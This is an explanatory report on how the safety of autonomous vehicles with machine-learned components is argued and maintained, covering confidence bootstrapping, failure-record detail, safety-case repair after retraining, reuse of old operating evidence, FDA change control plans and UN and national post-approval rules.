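Suppose the campus shuttle's engineers are 92% confident that it has no such fault and want 95% confidence that each further period will pass without a mishap. Safe operation so far then supports that claim for a next period five times as long. In the worst case, the fault, if present, had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far and has more than an 80% chance of causing a mishap in the next period.

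Bishop and colleagues call the period that the evidence supports the "confidence horizon". It shrinks in calendar time when a fleet grows. In one of their examples, a company runs 5 vehicles for 24 months, and those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more. The original five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will do so in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. The horizon grows again as safe operation accumulates, so decision-makers can use the calculation to control how fast the fleet expands.

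### A justification or a bet?

Bishop and colleagues themselves call the decision to operate such a system a "gamble". No earlier safe operation supports the first step. The shuttle's initial risk could be as high as 8%, and only evidence from development supports the belief that it is no higher.

Starting with a small fleet gives engineers more time to find a fault from near misses before it causes an accident, and fewer vehicles are running when one happens. It doesn't necessarily make a first accident less likely. If a fault causes one accident per million miles on average, the first takes a million miles on average, whether one car drives them or a thousand do.

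Requiring 95% confidence that a pilot will cause no deaths can also allow a high risk per mile. Human drivers cover about 4.7 million miles before the chance of a death reaches 5%. A pilot fleet with a 5% chance of killing someone in only 100,000 miles would be nearly 50 times as dangerous per mile. The real risk may be much lower, since the method gives a worst case, but a regulator who accepts 95% confidence accepts that the fleet could be this dangerous. For a small pilot, the regulator should therefore set a much stricter limit or demand stronger evidence from development.

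Koopman rejects the common versions of bootstrapping. In the abstract of his talk, *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that relying on initial mishap-free testing, "probably perfect" arguments or phased releases of updates exposes road users to undue risk. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he calls safety testing without a driver unsafe. He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing.

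Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a company may have to deploy a car while substantial uncertainty about its safety remains. They set four conditions: as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture, and a commitment to act on operational feedback, including near misses. The company must also already expect the car to be acceptably safe, and may not release a poor one on the promise of fixing it later.

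A clean test record can be misleading because many kinds of rare event can together be common. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After 100 million miles of testing, engineers would still not have seen about 18 of them. Together, those 18 would occur about once every 5.5 million miles.

Confidence bootstrapping can justify the size of the next step if the engineers' prior confidence is sound, but the method can't show that it is. Pedestrians share the risk without having agreed to it, so an independent assessor should examine the evidence for that confidence before the first trip. The company also needs a rule for when to stop. Under the method, a single mishap removes all confidence in future operation, and a change to the vehicle invalidates the calculation unless the company can show that the change didn't make the vehicle less safe.

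### Records without the type of failure

All these calculations need a record of failures, and its level of detail can change the answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous path. Some logs record which failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

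Salako and Muhammad derive the worst-case confidence for both kinds of log, each under two alternative beliefs about the best achievable performance. One belief sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, and the other sets a separate lower limit for each type of failure. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion classifications, and wants 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate.

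Without failures, all four calculations require the same amount of operation. The difference appears when the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications:

| What the log records | Belief about the lowest possible failure rates | Further correct classifications to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | Either belief | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure | Each type has a rate of at least 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
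| The type of failure | Only the total has a lower limit | No number is enough |

One car making ten classifications a second would take about 32 years to make 10 billion and about 32,000 years to make 10 trillion. A company with the less detailed log could therefore expect a large fleet to restore confidence soon, when a more detailed log would show that recovery is practically impossible.

The difference arises because a monitor can meet its overall target while almost never making one type of error. Suppose the failure was an unnecessary intervention. A sceptical assessor can argue that a good monitor's rare failures would nearly all be missed dangers, so this failure suggests that the monitor isn't good. The assessor can't make this argument without knowing the type of failure. The calculation still gives the worst case for the less detailed data, but not for what happened.

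The 10 trillion figure depends on the extremely small lower limit for each type, which nobody can measure directly. Even if the assessor could show that unnecessary interventions make up at least a tenth of the target rate, the same formula would still require about 3 trillion. The advantage of the less detailed log would remain roughly 300-fold.

When the types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. It is better to record enough data to identify the types later. After an unnecessary intervention, for example, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had allowed the path. They need the inputs from before the intervention, the software version and the operating conditions.

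Salako and Muhammad also calculate confidence for an assessor who is not sure that classifications are independent. This assessor's confidence rises at first as correct classifications accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because an unusually long run of easy conditions can explain the record better than a good monitor can.

### A component that changes every month

Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. For a fleet of that size, the zero-failure rule gives these times to show that a new version is at least as safe as human drivers in 2013:

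| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 16 months |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days |

A month is therefore enough to learn something useful about injuries. If injuries were independent, a month with as many as seven would still support 95% confidence that the fleet's injury rate was below the human rate. But a month without a death rules out only death rates above about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate.

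Even with 90% prior confidence that a version meets the engineering goal, driving the 69 million miles would take four months, and by then three or four newer versions would have replaced it. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, a version's first month of driving without a death raises confidence in the human-rate claim only from 90% to about 92%. A company that releases a new version every month therefore must establish nearly all its confidence about deaths before each release.

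Evidence from earlier versions can reduce the number of miles a new version needs to drive. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death and engineers were 99% sure that the new one was no worse, the new one would need about 19 million miles of its own, which is still slightly more than this fleet drives in a month.

Monthly changes are less of a problem for the campus shuttle's detector, because its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 is loose enough for engineers to check each version against it with several thousand labelled encounters before release. They can then use runtime evidence to check whether the test still represents the campus. The link between missed pedestrians and injuries still needs its own evidence.

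## What happens to the argument when the model is retrained or replaced?

After retraining the campus shuttle's detector, engineers can rerun the old test on the new version before release, but the test report is only one of several items in the safety case that describe the old version. They also have to find everything else the change affects, decide what to redo, and judge how much the old version's record still counts.

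### How one change spreads

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, treat a change as damage to the argument that engineers then repair. Their method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in terms of particular elements of the GSN diagram.
3. Follow the arrows to find what else it might affect.
4. Choose a repair.
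5. Restore the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

A repair can cause damage elsewhere, so engineers may have to go round again.

The third step follows fixed rules. Changing a goal, a strategy or an item of evidence casts doubt on whatever it supports, whatever supports it, and its link to its context. Changing an assumption or other context casts doubt on the elements attached to it and on everything below them. If the shuttle's engineers replace the detector, the old test report no longer supports G2, the limit on missed pedestrians, and the doubt spreads up to the top goal. If they relax assumption A1 to allow light rain, the doubt starts at the strategy and also spreads down to both sub-goals and the test report.

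These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify where a change might damage the argument, and an engineer then decides whether it does. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's trip system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and separate tests also support the 5-second claim. Someone then discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineers could accept a weaker argument based on the tests, but the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, they would have to restate the 2.7-second claim, but the 5-second claim would still hold because of the margin between them, which Kelly and McDermid compare to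 a car's crumple zone.

This design gives less protection to a learning component. The shuttle's detector missed 0.4 pedestrians per 1,000, below the limit of 1, but engineers can't know whether a retrained version is still within the limit until they test it. Independent lines of evidence also help less, because test results and mathematical proofs about a network both concern the same set of parameters, so replacing the model weakens both.

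GSN diagrams also leave out some dependencies, such as those between two items of evidence. For example, a monitor that compares a network's internal values with those from training depends on that network, even if no arrow connects their test reports. Engineers have to find such links before they use the diagram.

### Finding the affected evidence with a query

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) propose automating part of this search. They tag each assumption and item of evidence and, where possible, express it as a measurable quantity or a logical formula. After a change, engineers search for the relevant tags, and software checks whether the formulas still hold.

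Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a neural network sees an obstacle. The safety case claims that false detections affect only performance, because nothing will hit the vehicle from behind when it stops for no reason. In simplified form, the supporting formula is:

[*d*(*t*) ≥ *d*B and *FP*(*t*) and *F*(*t*)] → *d*(*t*′) > 0 for every *t*′ from *t* to *t* + *t*B

- *d* is the distance to whatever is following.
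- *d*B is the follower's maximum braking distance.
- *FP* means that the network has reported an object that is not there.
- *F* means that the combined sensor data also indicate a nearby object.
- *t*B is the longest time the vehicle needs to brake.

Suppose the vehicle moves to a hall where forklifts travel at 3 metres per second instead of 2. If they brake at 1 metre per second squared, their braking distance rises from 2 to 4.5 metres. Engineers can search for "braking distance", find the formula, and see that a following distance of 3 metres is no longer enough.

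Evaluating the formula alone would not reveal this problem. The formula is an if-then statement, which is logically true whenever its condition is false. A forklift that follows too closely makes the condition false, so the formula stays true even if the forklift hits the vehicle. Engineers therefore need to list the forklift's following distance as a separate assumption and check it directly.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three grades of change. In the easiest, all the evidence remains valid and engineers only update a stored value. For example, if the system processes more camera images per second, the vehicle travels less far before it reacts. In the second, some evidence fails but engineers can restore it, perhaps by collecting more data. In the third, the argument needs a new structure. For example, engineers might switch from a network that finds objects to one that classifies every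 pixel, and the two fail in different ways.

The team built a prototype that marks invalid evidence in red, but did not measure how reliably its searches find what a change affects. A search would miss an affected item if its tag were missing. After retraining, a search could instead return too much, since "detection" would match much of the safety case. The new model would also have to be tested, because no formula can supply its test results.

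### What survives retraining

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues want the assurance work after a change to be proportionate to the size of the change. Current practice is to repeat the whole AMLAS process for a retrained model, because nobody can predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. The idea of transfer assurance comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze large parts of a network and retrain only some layers.

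Engineers first build the component, its safety case and monitors for the conditions that would invalidate the case. When a monitor detects a problem, or a developer wants an improvement, people assess the effect on the safety case. If a new operating restriction is enough, they leave the model unchanged. Otherwise they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together to limit both.

Picardi and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need to repeat assurance work on old data and frozen parts of the model. They do not work this out for each AMLAS stage. If the shuttle's engineers retrained the detector with more images of children after the school opened, the division might look like this:

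| AMLAS stage | What can stay | What engineers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Description of the shuttle and the detector's role | Confirm that neither has changed |
| Requirements | Limit of 1 miss in 1,000 | Add a separate limit for children |
| Data | Checks on the old images and labels | Check the new images and the balance of the combined set |
| Learning | Design records for the frozen layers | Record the new training and internal tests |
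| Verification | Old test images, if nobody used them for training | Repeat every test and add new ones |
| Deployment | Hardware checks, if the computer is the same | Repeat the integration tests and update the monitors |

Test results from the old model cannot serve as evidence for the new one. Frozen layers still produce the same values for the same image, but the retrained layers use those values differently. The network may also lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The saving comes mainly from reusing data, since running 20,000 labelled images through a network is much cheaper than collecting and labelling them.

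Engineers should compare the old and new versions on each image as well as in total. Suppose the old detector missed 8 pedestrians in the test and the new one misses 6. The new version might detect 5 of the pedestrians the old one missed but miss 3 that the old one detected. If all 3 are wheelchair users, the new version has a new weakness that doesn't show in the improved total.

Transfer assurance is still a concept rather than a tested method. Picardi and colleagues say that engineers have no guidance on whether to collect more data, label a new subgroup or restrict the system's use.

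Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learning components, including one for systems that adapt over time. That template's three main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that developers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation can handle further changes. The last claim covers immediate responses to faults or attacks, security updates, and slower changes in maintenance or law.

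The template allows conventional change procedures for ordinary software but calls for additional checks on a learning component, including tests that a retrained version performs as well as the old one. Bloomfield and colleagues still keep a defeater in the diagram, because retesting may not remove the doubt about unintended behaviour. They recommend more testing when engineers can't trace a change to particular requirements, and releasing the new version to a few vehicles first when engineers lack practical controls. They also point out that refusing an update can be riskier than accepting it, for example when the old version has a critical flaw.

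### Does the old version's record still count?

After an update, engineers can state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and use conservative Bayesian inference to combine this belief with the operating records from before and after the update. The alternatives are to discard the old record, which wastes evidence, or to count it in full, which assumes that the update did no harm.

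Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a change of season, not of software. A car has driven in a city during autumn and winter, and its owner wants to make a claim about spring and summer. The calculation starts from these beliefs:

- In each season, there is an 80% probability that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of driving.
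- There is a 90% probability that summer is no worse than winter. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence in that claim is 0.844 if the car has no winter record, and 0.899 if it has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

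The two confidence figures appear too high for a worst case. With no winter record, the standard formula for a single system gives 0.827. For the same beliefs and 1,000 winter scenarios, a formula in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives 0.847. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios seems more accurate, since these formulas make the winter record equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios. By either estimate, old evidence counts for much less than new evidence.

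Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work, but earlier research by Salako and colleagues covers them. A new version might be no worse than the old one because developers used better methods, removed known defects or added an independent safety monitor. None of these guarantees that it is no worse, since bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Salako and colleagues recommend basing the belief that a new version is no worse on how often similar changes have reduced reliability.

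One of their examples is an autonomous car whose makers are 90% confident that it meets an engineering goal of 1 death in 10 billion miles. They want 95% confidence that it causes at most 1 in 100 million. The example concerns a move to a new city, but the same formulas apply to a new software version. They give these requirements:

| Old version's miles without a death | New miles needed if 95% sure it is no worse | New miles needed if 80% sure |
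|---|---|---|
| No old version | 76 million | 76 million |
| 1 million | 81 million | 87 million |
| 76 million | 51 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 7.6 billion | 88 million | 164 million |

With 95% confidence in the update, a good record for the old version can reduce the new driving required by more than three-quarters. But a very long record increases it, because the stated beliefs allow the new version to be bad exactly when the old one was excellent. This possibility gets more weight in the worst case as evidence grows that the old version was excellent. With only 80% confidence, the old record never helps.

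Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this effect with a stronger belief called unconditional improvement. Engineers must be equally confident that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate was. As the old record grows, confidence in the claim then approaches

*C* = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

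Here φ is the confidence that the new version is no worse, ε is the engineering goal, *p* is the claimed limit, and *n* is the new version's miles without a death. If *n* is zero, *C*, the confidence in the claim, equals φ, so engineers who are 95% sure that the new version is no worse could in theory be 95% confident in the claim without driving it at all.

Such a result is only as good as the reason for the belief. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider the belief justified when developers fix a known weakness and a probabilistic analysis shows that the new design is safer. They do not accept a better development process alone as justification, nor changes that improve performance without necessarily improving safety. Retraining a whole network rarely meets this standard, since nobody can show in advance that the new version fails only where the old one did.

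### When the belief is wrong

Overconfidence in an update can lead a company to stop testing far too early. Suppose engineers claim 95% confidence that an update has not made the system worse, but one in five similar updates has. If the previous version has a record of 460 million miles, they would stop testing after 17 million new miles. At 80% confidence, which matches the history of similar updates, they would need 92 million.

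In a simulator experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, a car with a safety monitor crashed more often with the fifth version of its driving network than with the second, even though the fifth was better on its own. Averaged over all traffic levels, the rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An engineer who reasonably assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes with both versions would have predicted a fall to 0.107.

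The belief must therefore concern the complete system in its intended use. A retrained detector's higher score on a test set does not show that the shuttle is no worse, because the monitor, the braking thresholds and the operators' habits all developed around the old detector.

### Changes approved in advance

In medicine, a regulator can approve a change before the manufacturer makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and a significant update can require another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the guidance in force for devices that use AI. It recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain three parts:

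- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed modifications without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

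*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of patients without it who test negative). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

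These requirements make "no worse than before" a testable claim, but the test needs enough patients. If a subgroup includes 100 patients with the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a real fall from 90% to 87% could easily go unnoticed.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts are compatible, because 28 of the 43 plans could date from 2024, but the shares depend on which devices and years the researchers counted. Dabek's team also found that only 72% of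 the plans publicly reported all four elements it looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

This is difficult partly because a manufacturer has to anticipate its changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses similar plans for Europe, observes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't do this when they apply. A plan can cover next year's retraining with images from more hospitals, but not the response to a hazard that nobody has listed, such as the one that emerged in the prostate cancer system.

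### Models that keep learning in use

A model that learns in use can change many times a day, but the methods above mostly assume that someone can examine each new version. Picardi and colleagues consider only retraining outside operation, and say they have no strategy yet for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally. Cheng and colleagues' searches would find the affected evidence after each change, but engineers would have no time to replace it.

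A statistical argument that each update is no worse than the last becomes weaker as updates accumulate. Suppose a model updates itself daily, and each update independently has a 99% chance of being no worse than the last. The chance that every update in a year is no worse is less than 3%. The final model might still be better than the first, but engineers could not establish this from their confidence in the individual updates.

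For changes that are too frequent to review, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring the component continuously and defining acceptable regions of change for its parameters. This can work if engineers understand how the parameter affects behaviour. Suppose the shuttle's detector scores each possible pedestrian and reports those above a threshold. The software may adjust only that threshold, between 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the threshold can only remove reports, so misses are most common at 0.4 and false alarms at 0.2. Tests at those two values therefore cover every version the software could produce.

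A network's millions of parameters have no such order. Even if each one stays within 1% of its original value, many small changes can combine to alter the output, and testing the two ends of each range would not find the worst combination. Engineers would need a mathematical proof covering all permitted values, or a much smaller set of adjustable parameters.

Bounding the permitted change is therefore the most direct argument, but engineers can also limit the effects the component can have. A verified safety layer like the one in Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee whatever the learned controller does, provided that the layer's own conditions hold. A measured detection rate would not be enough, because it can fall as the controller learns.

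A third option is to let a copy of the model learn while a frozen version controls the system. The copy takes over only after it passes a fixed set of tests, which turns continuous learning into periodic retraining. The system adapts more slowly, but engineers know which version is running and have evidence about it. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, manufacturers generally still lock their medical models after authorisation and put each later change through controlled validation.

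## What do regulators require after approval?

No law obliges manufacturers to use most of the methods described so far, but this is beginning to change for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, approved two instruments on automated driving. Where countries apply them, manufacturers must write a safety case before approval and keep monitoring their vehicles afterwards.

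### One set of requirements, two kinds of law

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share the same technical basis. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. The vehicles range from cars that let the driver look away on a motorway but may ask for help, to vehicles with no driver.

The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the Regulation and the GTR differ in legal force. The Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*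 (2026) reports that twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour does not oblige manufacturers in that country to follow the GTR.

The Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it should take effect around the end of January 2027. It will then bind every member that has neither objected nor opted out.

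### What the safety case must show

The manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the draft GTR required the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain, including its geographical limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The manufacturer also had to identify the hazards, explain how it had dealt with them, support its claims with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that its simulations were credible.

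The draft set no numerical limits on performance. One requirement is that the driving behaviour of the automated driving system (ADS) "shall not cause a collision". Testing cannot prove this, so in practice the manufacturer has to argue that such collisions will be rare enough, and a reviewer has to decide whether to accept that argument. Under the Regulation, the reviewer is a type-approval authority, the government body that approves vehicle models for sale. Under the GTR, it may be another assessor that the country designates.

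Some requirements cover harm that does not appear in crash statistics. A vehicle must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, and it must have a way to detect and respond to instructions from officials such as police officers. British draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives "move out of way" as an example of an instruction and lets the manufacturer rely on a remote operator or allow the officer to drive. Robotaxis in San Francisco, for example, have held up fire engines. A manufacturer could make the requirement a claim in its safety case and count the minutes its cars delay emergency vehicles.

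Reviewers can also run their own tests. The European Commission proposed guidance that would let them choose situations inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling risks. It covers development, production and operation, and internal and external auditors check it periodically.

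### What the manufacturer has to report

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to improve its hazard analysis. Each vehicle must carry a recorder whose data investigators can retrieve in a standard format. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the reporting duty covers "critical and significant occurrences". An annex to each instrument lists the reportable events, and the draft guidance adds report templates and thresholds for the critical ones.

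These thresholds raise the same difficulties as those for safety performance indicators. Some depend on whether the vehicle's crash recorder has triggered. In May 2026 the industry associations OICA (carmakers) and CLEPA (suppliers) warned that several of the triggers for heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash, and that the one for sudden deceleration is too sensitive. Raising that threshold would not solve the problem, because a lorry barely slows down when it hits a cyclist, so a limit high enough to exclude hard braking could also exclude the collision.

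The Commission is also studying leading indicators. In October 2026 it presented tests on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that following distance would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. This is useful, but crashes are so rare that even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms, and an automated vehicle may keep a safe distance from the car ahead while failing to see a pedestrian.

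A report need not lead to a change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under one proposed passage of the guidance manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, but the analysis may not identify any corrective action. Taking no action is sensible when the occurrence is a single blurred image. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement about its own product, so the authority should ask for the evidence behind a decision not to act.

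### When operation contradicts the safety case

Suppose the campus shuttle's manufacturer obtains approval in one country and sells the shuttle in another, where it fails to detect too many children. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British representative said it applied only to the authority that granted the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The authority with those powers may therefore be in a different country from the accidents.

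The second country can still use the general remedies of the 1958 agreement. If it finds that approved vehicles do not meet a regulation, it notifies the authority that approved them, which must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the problem. If the vehicles pose a safety risk, countries may also ban them from sale and use in their own territory.

The new requirements make it easier to bring such a challenge. Under an older rule, a headlamp that passes the prescribed test complies with the law even if it dazzles people on real roads. Regulation No. 185 directly requires vehicles to be free from unreasonable risk, so operating data could show that a vehicle breaks the rules even if it matches the approved design.

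The authority would still have to decide when a risk has become unreasonable. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts only if its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk within the declared operational design domain, but the guidance sets no limit for either. Waiting for deaths would take too long. A fleet that drove a million miles a month and killed people at twice the 2013 rate for human drivers would operate for nearly four years, on average, before its first death. Authorities therefore need limits on less serious events, such as near misses and failures to detect pedestrians, and the safety case is the natural place to agree on them before approval.

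The Regulation also has gaps. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The UN working group has a three-year extension to deal with such problems.

### Updates and learned driving software

An authority that receives an incident report needs to know which software the vehicle was running. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires a software identification number for updates made after a vehicle is registered. Regulation No. 185 has its own rules on approval after production. Manufacturers may also apply for a new approval to distinguish the software in registered vehicles from that in new ones. The identification number lets an authority count each version's incidents separately, but it provides no evidence that an update was safe.

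It is less clear how large a change must be to require another review by the authority. In May 2026 the working group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of topics to address later, along with changes to the monitoring and safety case requirements.

In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an "AI management system", a set of audited processes for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. This resembles the change plans that the FDA authorises in advance for medical devices, but an FDA plan specifies the modifications and tests for a particular product. An audit of general processes is weaker evidence because it can make a bad update less likely but can't show that an updated detector still finds wheelchair users.

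Japan has raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. These systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. Yet SAE's draft guidance on crashes calls for a root-cause analysis whenever the system is involved in a collision during approval tests. Without a separate pedestrian detector to examine, investigators may be able to conclude only that the network chose the wrong path. Japan wants the working group to define the issues first and then consider whether such systems need separate requirements.

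### How other road rules compare

| Rules | Is a safety case required? | Who reviews it? | Can monitoring change the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In substance, yes | Type-approval authority | Yes, through the EU's general powers over approved vehicles |
| Great Britain | Yes, through type approval under the UN Regulation | Type-approval authority | Yes, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
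| China's GB 44721:2026 | Probably, because China based it on the draft GTR | Government, through its control of market access | The ministry has promised a regulatory mechanism |
| United States, federal rules | No | Nobody | There is no approval to change, but the regulator can seek a recall |

**European Union.** Regulation 2022/1426 was Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving. According to its recitals, the manufacturer runs a safety management system, reports data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities, and supplements the prescribed tests with documents showing that the automated driving system is safe. Under general EU vehicle-approval law, authorities can demand corrections and restrict or withdraw vehicles that pose a serious risk. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the new UN Regulation to this framework soon.

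In Great Britain, an automated vehicle needs both type approval and authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* lists a structured safety case among the UN requirements for type approval. The draft Statement of Safety Principles would guide both authorisation and later monitoring. Its principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and protecting vulnerable road users. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical rules on evidence. Without them, an operator and a regulator could disagree about whether the same month of driving met the principles.

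In Britain, the Transport Research Laboratory's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* had already proposed that manufacturers supply safety performance indicators and that a separate "in-use regulator" compare them with targets and past performance. One purpose is to check whether the vehicle still complies with the safety case submitted at approval. The regulator could then impose new requirements, and the type approval could change. The framework is a research proposal, not law. It is close to the outer loop of a dynamic safety case, with a public body also reviewing the data.

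China's mandatory standard for cars, buses and lorries with conditional or high automation will take effect on 1 July 2027 (China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026)). It requires manufacturers to improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and to test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. China's representative told the UN drafting group that the national rules follow the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. The national rules may therefore rely less on the manufacturer's own safety argument than the UN text does.

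**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard covers automated driving. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the GTR into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case reviewer must judge whether an argument is convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked for clear and objective requirements and for safety case rules compatible with the American system.

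The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies mainly on voluntary measures and after-the-fact evidence. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluation and oversight. In July 2026 the agency began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. Companies must, however, report certain crashes. When NHTSA asked to renew this requirement, it said it had streamlined the reports to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports are lagging indicators, and without a safety case to compare them with, the agency can tell that a car hit someone but not which of the manufacturer's assumptions was false.

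### Aviation and the carmakers' AI standard

European aviation is stricter about models that change. EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. A company would therefore have no accepted way to show that an aircraft component that keeps learning in flight is safe. In November 2025 EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications.

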